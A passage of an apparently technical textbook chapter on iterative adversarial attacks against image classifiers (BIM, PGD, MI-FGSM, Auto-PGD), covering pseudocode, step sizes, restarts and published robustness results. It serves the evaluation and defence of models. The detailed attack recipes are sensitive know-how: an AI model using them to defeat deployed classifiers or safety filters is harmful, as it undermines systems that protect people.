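On a trained network, the slopes often change sign well before a pixel value has changed by the whole budget. An iterative attack therefore takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. Each step relies on the linear estimate only over the step size α instead of the full ε. Clipping after every step keeps the total change within the budget.

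### The loop

The attacker needs an image x with its correct label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a maximum number of steps N. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the untargeted attack runs as follows.

1. Start: set x′ = x, or set x′ to a random image within the budget and clip it to the valid range. Set best = x′.
2. Gradient: compute g = ∇J(x′, y) with respect to the pixel values of x′.
3. Sign step: set x′ = x′ + α · sign(g).
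4. Clip to epsilon: for every i, set x′_i = min(x_i + ε, max(x_i − ε, x′_i)).
5. Clip to the valid range: for every i, set x′_i = min(255, max(0, x′_i)).
6. Stop on success: if the classifier's label for x′ is not y, return x′.
7. Keep the best: if J(x′, y) is greater than J(best, y), set best = x′.
8. Continue: go back to line 2 until N steps are complete, then return best and count the attack on this image as a failure.

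The next gradient computation reuses the forward pass that checks the label in line 6, so N steps require N backward passes and N + 1 forward passes.

Line 4 uses the original image x, so the attacker has to keep a copy of it. If the code clips around the previous x′ instead, each step stays within the budget, but the total change can grow to Nα. As Tao and colleagues point out, the two clips together are a projection, meaning they return the nearest image that satisfies both limits. Their order makes no difference, because the original image satisfies both limits.

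The attack maximises the loss in order to change the label, but the image with the highest loss is not always misclassified. Suppose one step gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92 and the label is still right. If another step gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, the loss is only 0.80, but the label is wrong. An attack that returned the image with the highest loss would choose the first image and discard the misclassified one. The pseudocode in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by following the gradient of one loss and choosing the best image by another, which can be whether the label is wrong.

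Not all software includes line 6. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that the standard PGD implementations in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, never check for success during the run. An evaluator who uses one of them runs all N steps on every image and can miss a success that a later step undoes. An attacker may still want to continue after the label changes, for example to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, but the code should store the misclassified image first.

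For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class t and reverses the sign of the step:

x′ = x′ − α · sign(∇J(x′, t))

The loop then stops when the label equals t, and the best image is the one with the lowest J(x′, t). The attacker must change both the label in the loss and the sign of the step. Using t with a plus sign drives the image away from the target, while using the true label y with a minus sign makes the classifier more certain of the right answer.

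### Two pixel values followed through seven steps

Suppose ε = 8 and α = 2. Pixel value A starts at 100, so it can range from 92 to 108. Pixel value B starts at 253, so the budget would allow 245 to 261, but an 8-bit image cannot store values above 255.

| Step | Sign at A | A before clipping | A after clipping | Sign at B | B before clipping | B after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 102 | 102 | + | 255 | 255 |
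| 2 | + | 104 | 104 | + | 257 | 255 |
| 3 | + | 106 | 106 | + | 257 | 255 |
| 4 | − | 104 | 104 | + | 257 | 255 |
| 5 | + | 106 | 106 | + | 257 | 255 |
| 6 | + | 108 | 108 | + | 257 | 255 |
| 7 | + | 110 | 108 | + | 257 | 255 |

The gradient's sign at A can reverse at step 4 even though A has moved only a little, because the gradient there depends on all the other pixel values, which have also moved. FGSM would have moved A straight to 108 using only the first gradient. The reversal uses up two of the iterative attack's steps, one to move A back and one to return it to where it was. At step 7 the sign step takes A to 110, and the clip to epsilon returns it to 108. The clip to the valid range stops B at 255, a change of only 2, which is well within its budget.

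If the attack had ended after step 4, A would have finished at 104, halfway to the edge. Iterative attacks can therefore end at images that are not corners of the box, as Kurakin and colleagues observed in their results.

### When the loop repeats itself

In the example, A can only take the nine even values from 92 to 108. The other pixel values are similarly limited, so the attack can reach only a finite number of images. If the classifier has no randomness, the next image depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same sequence of images forever.

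Doldo and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Their code stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of every perturbation and ends the attack when one recurs. Each image gets the same result as in the full run, because the remaining steps could only repeat perturbations that had already failed to fool the classifier. On some models this removed up to 96% of the computation.

The cycles they found lay on the boundary of the box. In the simplest kind, the loss peaks outside the budget, and the attack jumps back and forth along the edge, on either side of the permitted point nearest the peak. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7, while the cosine between sign vectors two steps apart settled at 1. Because the vectors contain only +1 and −1, a cosine of 0.7 means that about 15% of the pixel values were reversing direction at every step.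 The others stayed at a limit.

Successful attacks usually finish much sooner. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with α = ε/4 and needed a median of three steps. Three steps can change a pixel value by at most three quarters of the budget, so at least half of the images changed label before any pixel value could reach the limit.

### BIM as Kurakin and colleagues ran it

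The basic iterative method starts from the original image and uses a step of one grey level. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4, 10 for 8, 20 for 16 and 36 for 32. They chose this rule by judgement, to let the attack reach the edge of the box while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

The rule allows few reversals, meaning steps in the opposite direction to the rest. A pixel value that makes r reversals in N steps and is never clipped ends N − 2r grey levels from where it began. With a budget of 8 and 10 steps, it can make one reversal and still reach the edge of the budget. Every budget of 16 or more leaves four spare steps, enough for two reversals.

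Their least-likely-class method runs the targeted loop with t set to the class with the lowest probability, using the same step size and number of steps.

In the comparison on 50,000 ImageNet images described earlier, FGSM also lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five most probable) by about 40% even at the smallest budgets, while BIM stopped improving at a budget of about 48 grey levels. Each BIM step changes a pixel value by at most one grey level, so no value can move more than 48 levels in 48 steps. A run with a budget of 64 therefore produces the same first 48 images as a run with a budget of 48. The larger budget can only help in later steps, and those evidently added little.

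The least-likely-class method caused the classifier to mislabel most images even at small budgets. On the samples of 102 images that Kurakin and colleagues drew for a later experiment, it cut top-1 accuracy to 1.0% at a budget of 16, compared with 28.4% for BIM. This is surprising because any image that reaches the target class also counts as a success for the untargeted attack. BIM therefore failed to find misclassified images that existed within its budget. More steps of the same kind might have helped, but the choice of loss also matters, as a later section explains.

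### Finer changes survive a camera less well

Kurakin and colleagues then tested whether the attacks would still work after the images were printed and photographed. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photographs automatically using printed QR codes. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

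They measure the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again in the photograph. An adversarial image is successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the attacked version wrongly. The table shows top-1 results for a budget of 16, with a separate random sample of 102 images for each method.

| Method | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
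|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The order of the attacks reversed on printed images, where the attack that did best on the image files did worst and FGSM lost almost none of its effectiveness. The samples are small, but at budgets of 2, 4 and 8, FGSM also had the lowest destruction rate and the least-likely-class method had the highest.

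In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues kept only images on which the digital attack had succeeded with a confidence of at least 0.8. At a budget of 16, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% for BIM and 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. Their explanation is that iterative attacks reach high confidence by subtly adjusting many pixel values to one another, and that printing and photographing the images disturbs these adjustments. FGSM applies one coarse pattern that does not depend on precise coordination between pixels.

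Tests of simpler alterations on 1,000 images gave similar results. Changes of brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more damaging, with destruction rates as high as 80% to 90% for the iterative methods. An attack that is stronger when the network receives its exact pixel values may therefore be weaker when those values are altered first.

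### PGD as half of a training problem

Mądry and colleagues arrived at the same loop from the question of how to train a robust network. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, a search for the worst permitted change to one image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even the worst changes produce a small loss. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking each batch of training images and then updating the weights on the attacked versions.

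The quality of the attack affects training as well as testing. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the outer problem can use the gradient at the image that solves the inner one. Neural networks do not strictly meet those conditions, because ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

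Madry et al. solved the inner maximization problem with PGD, starting from a random point in the box around each image. During training they used one start per image, because each image would get a new start on the next pass through the data. In testing, the attacker can run PGD from several points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

The starting point can decide whether the attack succeeds, as in this example with a single pixel value, a budget of 8 and three classes, where "cat" is the right answer. If the pixel value changes by δ, the dog logit minus the cat logit is −1 + 0.1δ, and the ship logit minus the cat logit is −3 − 0.4δ. At δ = 0, the cross-entropy loss is 0.35 and its slope is positive, so BIM moves upwards until it reaches δ = 8. There the loss is 0.60, but the dog logit is still 0.2 below the cat logit, so the label has not changed. At δ = −8, the loss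 is 0.87 and the network classifies the image as a ship. BIM never gets there, however many steps it takes, because it always starts at δ = 0. A random start leads to δ = −8 if it falls below about −1.2, which happens in roughly 42% of runs. Ten independent starts would almost certainly include a successful one.

This difficulty can arise even in a simple model, since every logit in this example is linear. Gowal and colleagues measured how often it occurs by generating a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Where a successful change existed, PGD with two random starts found it 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the rate dropped to 92.39%. That case is more likely with a well-trained classifier, which leaves the attacker fewer wrong classes to reach.

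An attack called PGD may or may not use a random start. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the name for the loop with either start. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both BIM and "PGD" start at the original image and differ in the number of steps. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, BIM reduced accuracy to 0.11% and "PGD" to 0.07%. These details make little difference against such a network, but an evaluator testing a defended one should state where the attack started.

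### Where the attacks end up

The inner problem looks hard because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the box, and an attack that follows the gradient uphill could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues studied this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary networks and networks they had trained against PGD.

Madry et al. first plotted the loss along 20 runs from random starts around the same image. It rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. They then chose five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each one until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. The final losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

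The runs found different maxima, and the loss appears to have many separate peaks of about the same height. The distances between the end points were close to those expected between random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

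The loss also leveled off quickly in a recent experiment. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images for each of three small networks. The networks classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The average loss stopped rising before the last step on all three.

Durgule compares two PGD-trained networks whose loss curves were similar under attacks with a budget of 0.1, as one would expect, since their robust accuracies at that budget were 73.0% and 75.3%. Their robust accuracies differed by almost 60 percentage points only at a budget of 0.2. The comparison therefore does not support Durgule's further argument that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

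### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustering of the final losses that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and they expected no such attack to find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every first-order attack.

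They compared the idea to modern cryptography, where a system must withstand every adversary with realistic computing power, but not one with unlimited power. Since almost all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, a defence against all first-order attacks would cover most practical attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

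Their tests on other attacks offer some support. The PGD-trained MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest version of PGD they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 starts. Its accuracy was higher against every other attack tested, including 95.6% against FGSM and at least 95.4% against attacks computed on other networks. But most of the other attacks used much less computation. When PGD and a targeted attack each used 40 steps and one start, accuracy was 93.2% under PGD and 92.7% under the targeted attack, so PGD was not the strongest attack with equal computation.

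The restarts are also evidence that the maxima in the clustering result are not all equally good, because extra starts would otherwise achieve nothing. Going from one start to 20 lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3% under the 100-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later released another MNIST network for anyone to attack, and their leaderboard, *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), shows a similar drop, from 92.52% with one start to 89.62% with 50. The extra starts fooled that network on 290 more of the 10,000 test images.

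The two findings are compatible, because final losses can lie close together and still fall on both sides of the value at which the label changes. The clustering experiment also covered only five images per dataset. If restarts matter for about 3% of images, a random sample of five has only a 14% chance of including any of them.

Other networks do not show the clustering. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied defences that penalise the logits during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of pairs of training images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The team ran PGD from 10,000 random starts around single MNIST images and plotted the final losses. For some images the losses were widely spread, and only a few starts reached the value that guarantees a wrong label.

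The table shows how much those extra starts changed the accuracy of three of their MNIST networks. All runs used 200 steps, the same step size and a budget of 76.5 grey levels.

| Training | Accuracy, 1 start | Accuracy, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Training against PGD | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two logit penalties made the loss surface rough enough to trap the attack at poor maxima, but left the network almost as easy to fool as before. Mądry and colleagues examined only ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and a different defence can remove the clustering they saw there. Even on the PGD-trained network, Mosbach and colleagues gained almost five points from the extra starts.

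The conjecture also fails as a statement about the best possible attack, since later gradient attacks beat standard PGD on many models. Croce and Hein found that one of these, a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, was stronger than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. On the MNIST leaderboard, the best attack lowered accuracy to 88.00%, compared with 89.62% for PGD with 50 starts. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.25%, although Mądry and colleagues had expected attackers without gradients to be weaker than those with them.

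The evidence supports a more modest version of the claim, that a well-run PGD attack gives a good first estimate of robust accuracy for networks trained against PGD. On the MNIST leaderboard, repeated PGD came within two percentage points of the best attack anyone submitted over almost four years. On ImageNet, Doldo and colleagues report that PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by AutoAttack, a set of attacks that takes much more computation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L-infinity robustness.

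The robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so resistance to PGD does not guarantee robustness. The gap depends on the network and on how the attacker sets the steps and restarts.

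## Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the restarts

An iterative attack can fail because its step size and number of steps keep it from using the whole budget. In N steps of size α, a pixel value moves at most Nα. If the attack starts from the original image, the value has to move by ε to reach either edge of its permitted range, so Nα must be at least ε. With a random start, the value can begin at one edge when the loss is highest at the other, so Nα must be at least 2ε.

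For a budget of 8/255, the limits in grey levels are:

| Steps | Smallest α from the original image | Smallest α from a random start | Distance covered with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80 |

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) ran 40 steps of ε/40 from the original image and 40 steps of 2ε/40 from a random start, so that every pixel could "reach all possible values". The MNIST setting of Mądry and colleagues, 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, covers a distance of 0.4. That is enough from the original image but less than the 0.6 a pixel may need from a random start. A mid-grey pixel has a one in three chance of starting too far from the edge it needs to reach. But few MNIST pixels are mid-grey, and a black pixel can only move between 0 and 0.3, so 0.4 is enough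 from any start.

Both conditions are minimums, because each step a pixel value takes backward also cancels a step forward, leaving it two steps short. With a budget of 8 and ten steps of 0.8, a value that takes one step backward ends 6.4 from its original value. To allow for reversals, an attacker needs larger steps or more of them.

Most recent papers leave that room. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), on compact robust networks, used ten steps of 2/255, and *DRIFT* (2025), a defence paper, used 40 smaller steps. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) attacked object detectors with ten steps, and *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 to compare attacks on defended classifiers. The exception is *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which set α to ε/N, a usual choice for attacks that have to work on other networks.

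| Source | Epsilon | Steps | Step size | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues (2026) | 16/255 | 10 | ε/10 | ε |
| *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* | 8/255 | 10 | ε/4 | 2.5ε |
| Kang and Baek | 2/255 to 8/255 | 10 | ε/4 | 2.5ε |
| *DRIFT* | 4/255 | 40 | ε/10 | 4ε |
| Durgule | 0.1 and 0.2 | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | 500 | ε/4 | 125ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | 4/255 and 8/255 | up to 1,000 | ε/4 | 250ε |

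### Steps that are too small, too large or fixed

If the steps are too small, PGD can do worse than FGSM, which goes straight to the edge of the budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports an example with cybersecurity classifiers that take tabular data instead of images. PGD was weaker than FGSM on both datasets when the step size was 0.01, the largest budget divided by the number of steps. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size increased, and it beat FGSM at 0.05 and above. The paper recommends a step size of ε/N for each budget ε, where N is the number of steps, but a feature that changes direction during the attack can then still fall short of the edge.

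If the step is 2ε, every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves to an edge of its permitted range, wherever it was before, so the attack jumps between corners of the permitted box and never tests the images in between. Croce and Hein compared this step size with ε/10 and ε/4, using five runs of 100 steps on each network. The table shows robust accuracy on five defended CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, using the cross-entropy loss. The last column is Auto-PGD, which sets its step sizes automatically.

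| Defence | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

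On the first three networks the large step does worst, as expected. On the last two it beats both smaller steps by a wide margin. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences distort the loss so much that following it uphill in small steps no longer works, and that jumping between corners acts as an "informed random search". An evaluator who finds that 2ε works best should therefore suspect the gradients. The lower accuracy found with 2ε should not be trusted either, since other attacks brought accuracy on the feature-scattering network below 38%.

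A fixed step of moderate size can repeatedly overshoot the best pixel value without reaching it. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value has risen by 3 grey levels, and α is 2. The increase goes to 2, then 4, and then alternates between the two until the attack ends. If the attacker halves the step when the increase is 4, the next move takes it to 3.

Croce and Hein observed the same stalling on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced by two kinds of adversarial training. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps at most sizes. It rose for longer only at the very small sizes, but the final results there were no better. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, since 900 of 1,000 steps may not improve the attack at all.

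*Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports a similar problem in attacks on models that take images and text. In the five samples it plots, with a fixed step size, the loss began to swing widely after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Reducing the step size over time steadied the attack. For an attack on a classifier, this alternation matters little if the code stores the first misclassified image.

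### Momentum and MI-FGSM

Momentum reduces these swings by letting earlier gradients influence the current step. The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues published in 2018, keeps a running total m of past gradients and moves in the direction of its sign:

m_{t+1} = μ m_t + g_t / ‖g_t‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(m_{t+1}))

Here g_t is the gradient at step t, and dividing by its L1 norm stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, the value used in *DRIFT*, all past gradients count equally. Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 over three steps, in arbitrary units. BIM moves the pixel value up twice and then down. With μ = 1 the running totals are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so MI-FGSM moves it up three times.

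MI-FGSM is mainly meant to produce attacks that transfer to other networks. It won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS 2017 conference. Tao and colleagues compared it with BIM on 1,000 images, computing the attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. On the ResNet-50 itself, the success rate was 99.7% for BIM and 100% for MI-FGSM. On a VGG-16, it was 36.3% for BIM and 59.4% for MI-FGSM.

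Taking more steps can also reduce transfer. In the same study, BIM's success against an Inception v3 network fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to step sizes that do not shrink. A closer fit to the network used to craft the examples could explain it equally well, because low success on a second network does not mean that the attack failed to raise the loss on the first.

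Momentum helps a white-box attacker only slightly. In Croce and Hein's runs with a step of ε/4, adding momentum lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks from 44.83% to 44.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.88% to 90.29% on MNIST.

### How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the box and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only N, the number of steps. Croce and Hein fixed the other settings in advance and used the same ones for every network.

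Write P for the two clips, f for the loss, η for the current step size and x_k for the image after k steps. For an L-infinity budget, each update has two parts:

z = P(x_k + η · sign(∇f(x_k)))

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

The point z is where plain PGD would go. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move. The first step has no previous move, so it goes all the way to z.

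Auto-PGD's initial step size η is 2ε, so the first step ends at a corner of the L-infinity ball, and from the original image it gives exactly the FGSM image. After that, momentum keeps the attack from jumping between corners. For example, with a budget of 8, if a pixel's perturbation has been at +8 for two steps when its gradient turns negative, plain PGD with a step of 16 would move it to −8, while Auto-PGD moves it to 8 − 0.75 × 16 = −4.

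At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve η. The intervals between them, as fractions of the whole run, follow this rule:

d_1 = 0.22 and d_{j+1} = max(d_j − 0.03, 0.06)

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. Each checkpoint is the running total of the intervals, multiplied by N and rounded up. With N = 100, the first checkpoint is at step 22. The next interval is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19, which gives step 41, and the one after is 0.16, which gives step 57. The remaining checkpoints are at steps 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

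At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The algorithm did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first condition misses. Suppose the loss rises for three steps, falls back to its starting value on the fourth and then repeats. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition does not hold, even though the attack is making no progress.

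Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it should start from the best image found. The table shows a run of 100 steps with a budget of 8 grey levels, in which η starts at 16 and the algorithm halves it at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to avoid condition 1 | η after halving |
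|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The schedule depends on N, the planned number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are not equivalent to a 100-step run. In the longer run, the step size cannot shrink until step 220. In Croce and Hein's plots, runs with a larger N raised the loss more slowly but ended with a higher loss. An evaluator should therefore set N to the number of steps the attack will take.

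As published, the algorithm returns the image with the highest loss, so the code still needs to check the label at every step.

### How much the adaptive step gains

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. The six were PGD with and without momentum, each with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had five runs of 100 steps. They repeated the comparison with three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss (the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit), and the DLR loss, a rescaled margin explained in a later section. Auto-PGD did at least as well as the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

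This is a demanding test, because the best of the six settings differs from network to network and an attacker would have to run all six to find it. In the cross-entropy results, though, two of the 32 are ties, and 27 of the 30 wins are by less than one percentage point. Auto-PGD lost by more than a point on six networks, and by as much as 6.8 points on one trained by adversarial interpolation. The best setting on all six was PGD without momentum and with a step of 2ε. Croce and Hein attribute such losses mainly to gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial images. Auto-PGD's main advantage is thus that the attacker doesn't have to choose a step size, since a poor choice can weaken the attack by several points.

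Later work mostly agrees. Liu and colleagues gave PGD and Auto-PGD 500 steps each against a defended CIFAR-10 network, with Auto-PGD's steps divided into ten runs of 50. Auto-PGD fooled the network on 0.73% of the test images that PGD had missed, and PGD on fewer than 0.03% that Auto-PGD had missed. Auto-PGD did poorly with 20 steps or fewer in total, but the researchers had split those steps among five runs, so each run had at most four steps and almost no time to explore and then refine.

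Doldo and colleagues concluded the opposite, that PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 is often the stronger attack. Their Auto-PGD runs beat PGD on only two of seven networks. But Croce and Hein also tested one of these networks, at the same budget and with 500 steps. Both teams measured about 62% accuracy on it under PGD. Under Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein measured 61.47% and Doldo and colleagues 69.35%. Since the PGD figures agree so closely, a fault in Doldo and colleagues' Auto-PGD runs seems more likely than a weakness in the algorithm.

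Newer step-size schemes have so far shown little measured benefit for white-box attacks. Tao and colleagues modified MI-FGSM so that the step size it implicitly applies to each pixel value never grows. Success on the attacked ResNet-50 was already 100% and stayed there. Transfer to VGG-16 rose from 59.4% to 67.2%, and to a vision transformer from 12.5% to 13.4%. They tuned the new method's step between two and four times ε/N but kept MI-FGSM at ε/N, so some of the gain may come from the greater total distance the new method's steps can cover. Their proof that the method converges assumes that the loss is concave inside the box.

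*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still counts Auto-PGD among the best attacks for L-infinity budgets. The paper's adapted version searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and it still halves the step size at checkpoints and returns to the best image found so far.

### More steps or more starts?

Extra steps help while the attack is still making progress, so stopping early can overstate a model's robustness. Huang and colleagues attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, under an L2 budget. With five restarts, a ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct labels under 10 steps and 8.4% under 200. The same increase in steps lowered the figure for a DINO ViT-S/16 by only 2.0 points.

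Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would collapse; its rank correlation with the later loss of accuracy was −0.006. A better predictor was how much more 10 steps lowered the gap between logits than one step did, relative to the drop predicted by the linear estimate. Its rank correlation with the collapse was 0.811, and 0.819 in a separate test with an L-infinity budget of 0.375 grey levels. If 10 steps lower the gap much more than one step does, 100 steps will probably lower it further. This measure helps in choosing which models to attack for longer, since going from 10 to 200 steps on all 42 encoders raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

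Too few steps can also change the kind of failure an evaluator sees. Kang and Baek found that a detector built from spiking neurons kept 71% of its detections under 10-step PGD, although nearly all of them were wrong. They call this a new failure mode and argue that ten steps were enough to establish it. Their own figures make that doubtful, because the attack was meant to suppress detections, and Auto-PGD with 100 steps removed 89% of them, compared with 29% for the 10-step attack.

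Once an attack settles into a cycle, only a new start can help. On the twelve defended networks that Doldo and colleagues attacked, successful runs took a median of two or three steps and a mean of no more than eight. Most of the remaining steps went to images whose label never changed. They therefore tried restarting from a new random point whenever the attack began to cycle, up to 500 steps in total. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven networks, and on one of them it required eleven times as many steps on the images that survived.

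Restarts matter much more when the result depends on where the attack begins, as it did on the logit-pairing networks described earlier. If a single random start succeeds on an image with probability q, at least one of R independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. For q = 0.1, this is 41% with five starts and 88% with twenty. The starts have to be random, because repeating a deterministic attack from the original image gives the same result.

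An evaluator can tell whether to add steps or restarts by plotting the loss and the accuracy against the step number. If either curve is still changing at the end, the attack needs more steps. If both are flat but the final losses differ widely between restarts, it needs more restarts. If both are flat and the restarts agree, adding steps or restarts will probably help little, and trying a different objective is a better use of the computation.

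One way to change the objective is to aim each run at a different wrong class. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of untargeted Auto-PGD with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, using versions of the DLR loss. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Accuracy was 44.28% with the targeted runs and 46.03% with the restarts on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and 37.29% and 48.96% on the feature-scattering network. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain part of the smaller differences but hardly a gap of almost 12 points. On MNIST, the random restarts gave lower accuracy on six of nine networks.

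## What the attack costs beside L2 and L0 attacks

Running the network takes most of an attack's computing time, so researchers usually measure the computation in forward-backward passes per image. FGSM needs one. Under Kurakin and colleagues' rule, BIM needs 10 passes for a budget of 8 grey levels and 36 for a budget of 32. PGD usually needs 10 to 100 for each restart. In their hardest MNIST test, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or up to 2,000 passes per image.

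Carlini and Wagner's attacks need far more passes. To compare loss functions, they tried 20 values of a constant c for each image and ran 10,000 steps at each value, or 200,000 passes per image. They used Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size of each variable. They report that Adam comes within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so 20,000 passes would usually have given almost the same result.

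In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) measured how much computation a more typical run takes. They allowed nine values of c and 10,000 steps for each, and ended a search early when it stopped improving.

| Attack | Runs × steps | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| BIM, budget of 8 | 1 × 10 | 10 |
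| PGD, CIFAR-10 test by Mądry and colleagues | 1 × 20 | 20 |
| PGD, their hardest MNIST test | 20 × 100 | 2,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, run by Rony and colleagues | 9 × up to 10,000 | 21,309 (ImageNet) to 54,007 (MNIST) |
| Carlini-Wagner loss comparison | 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 |

### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

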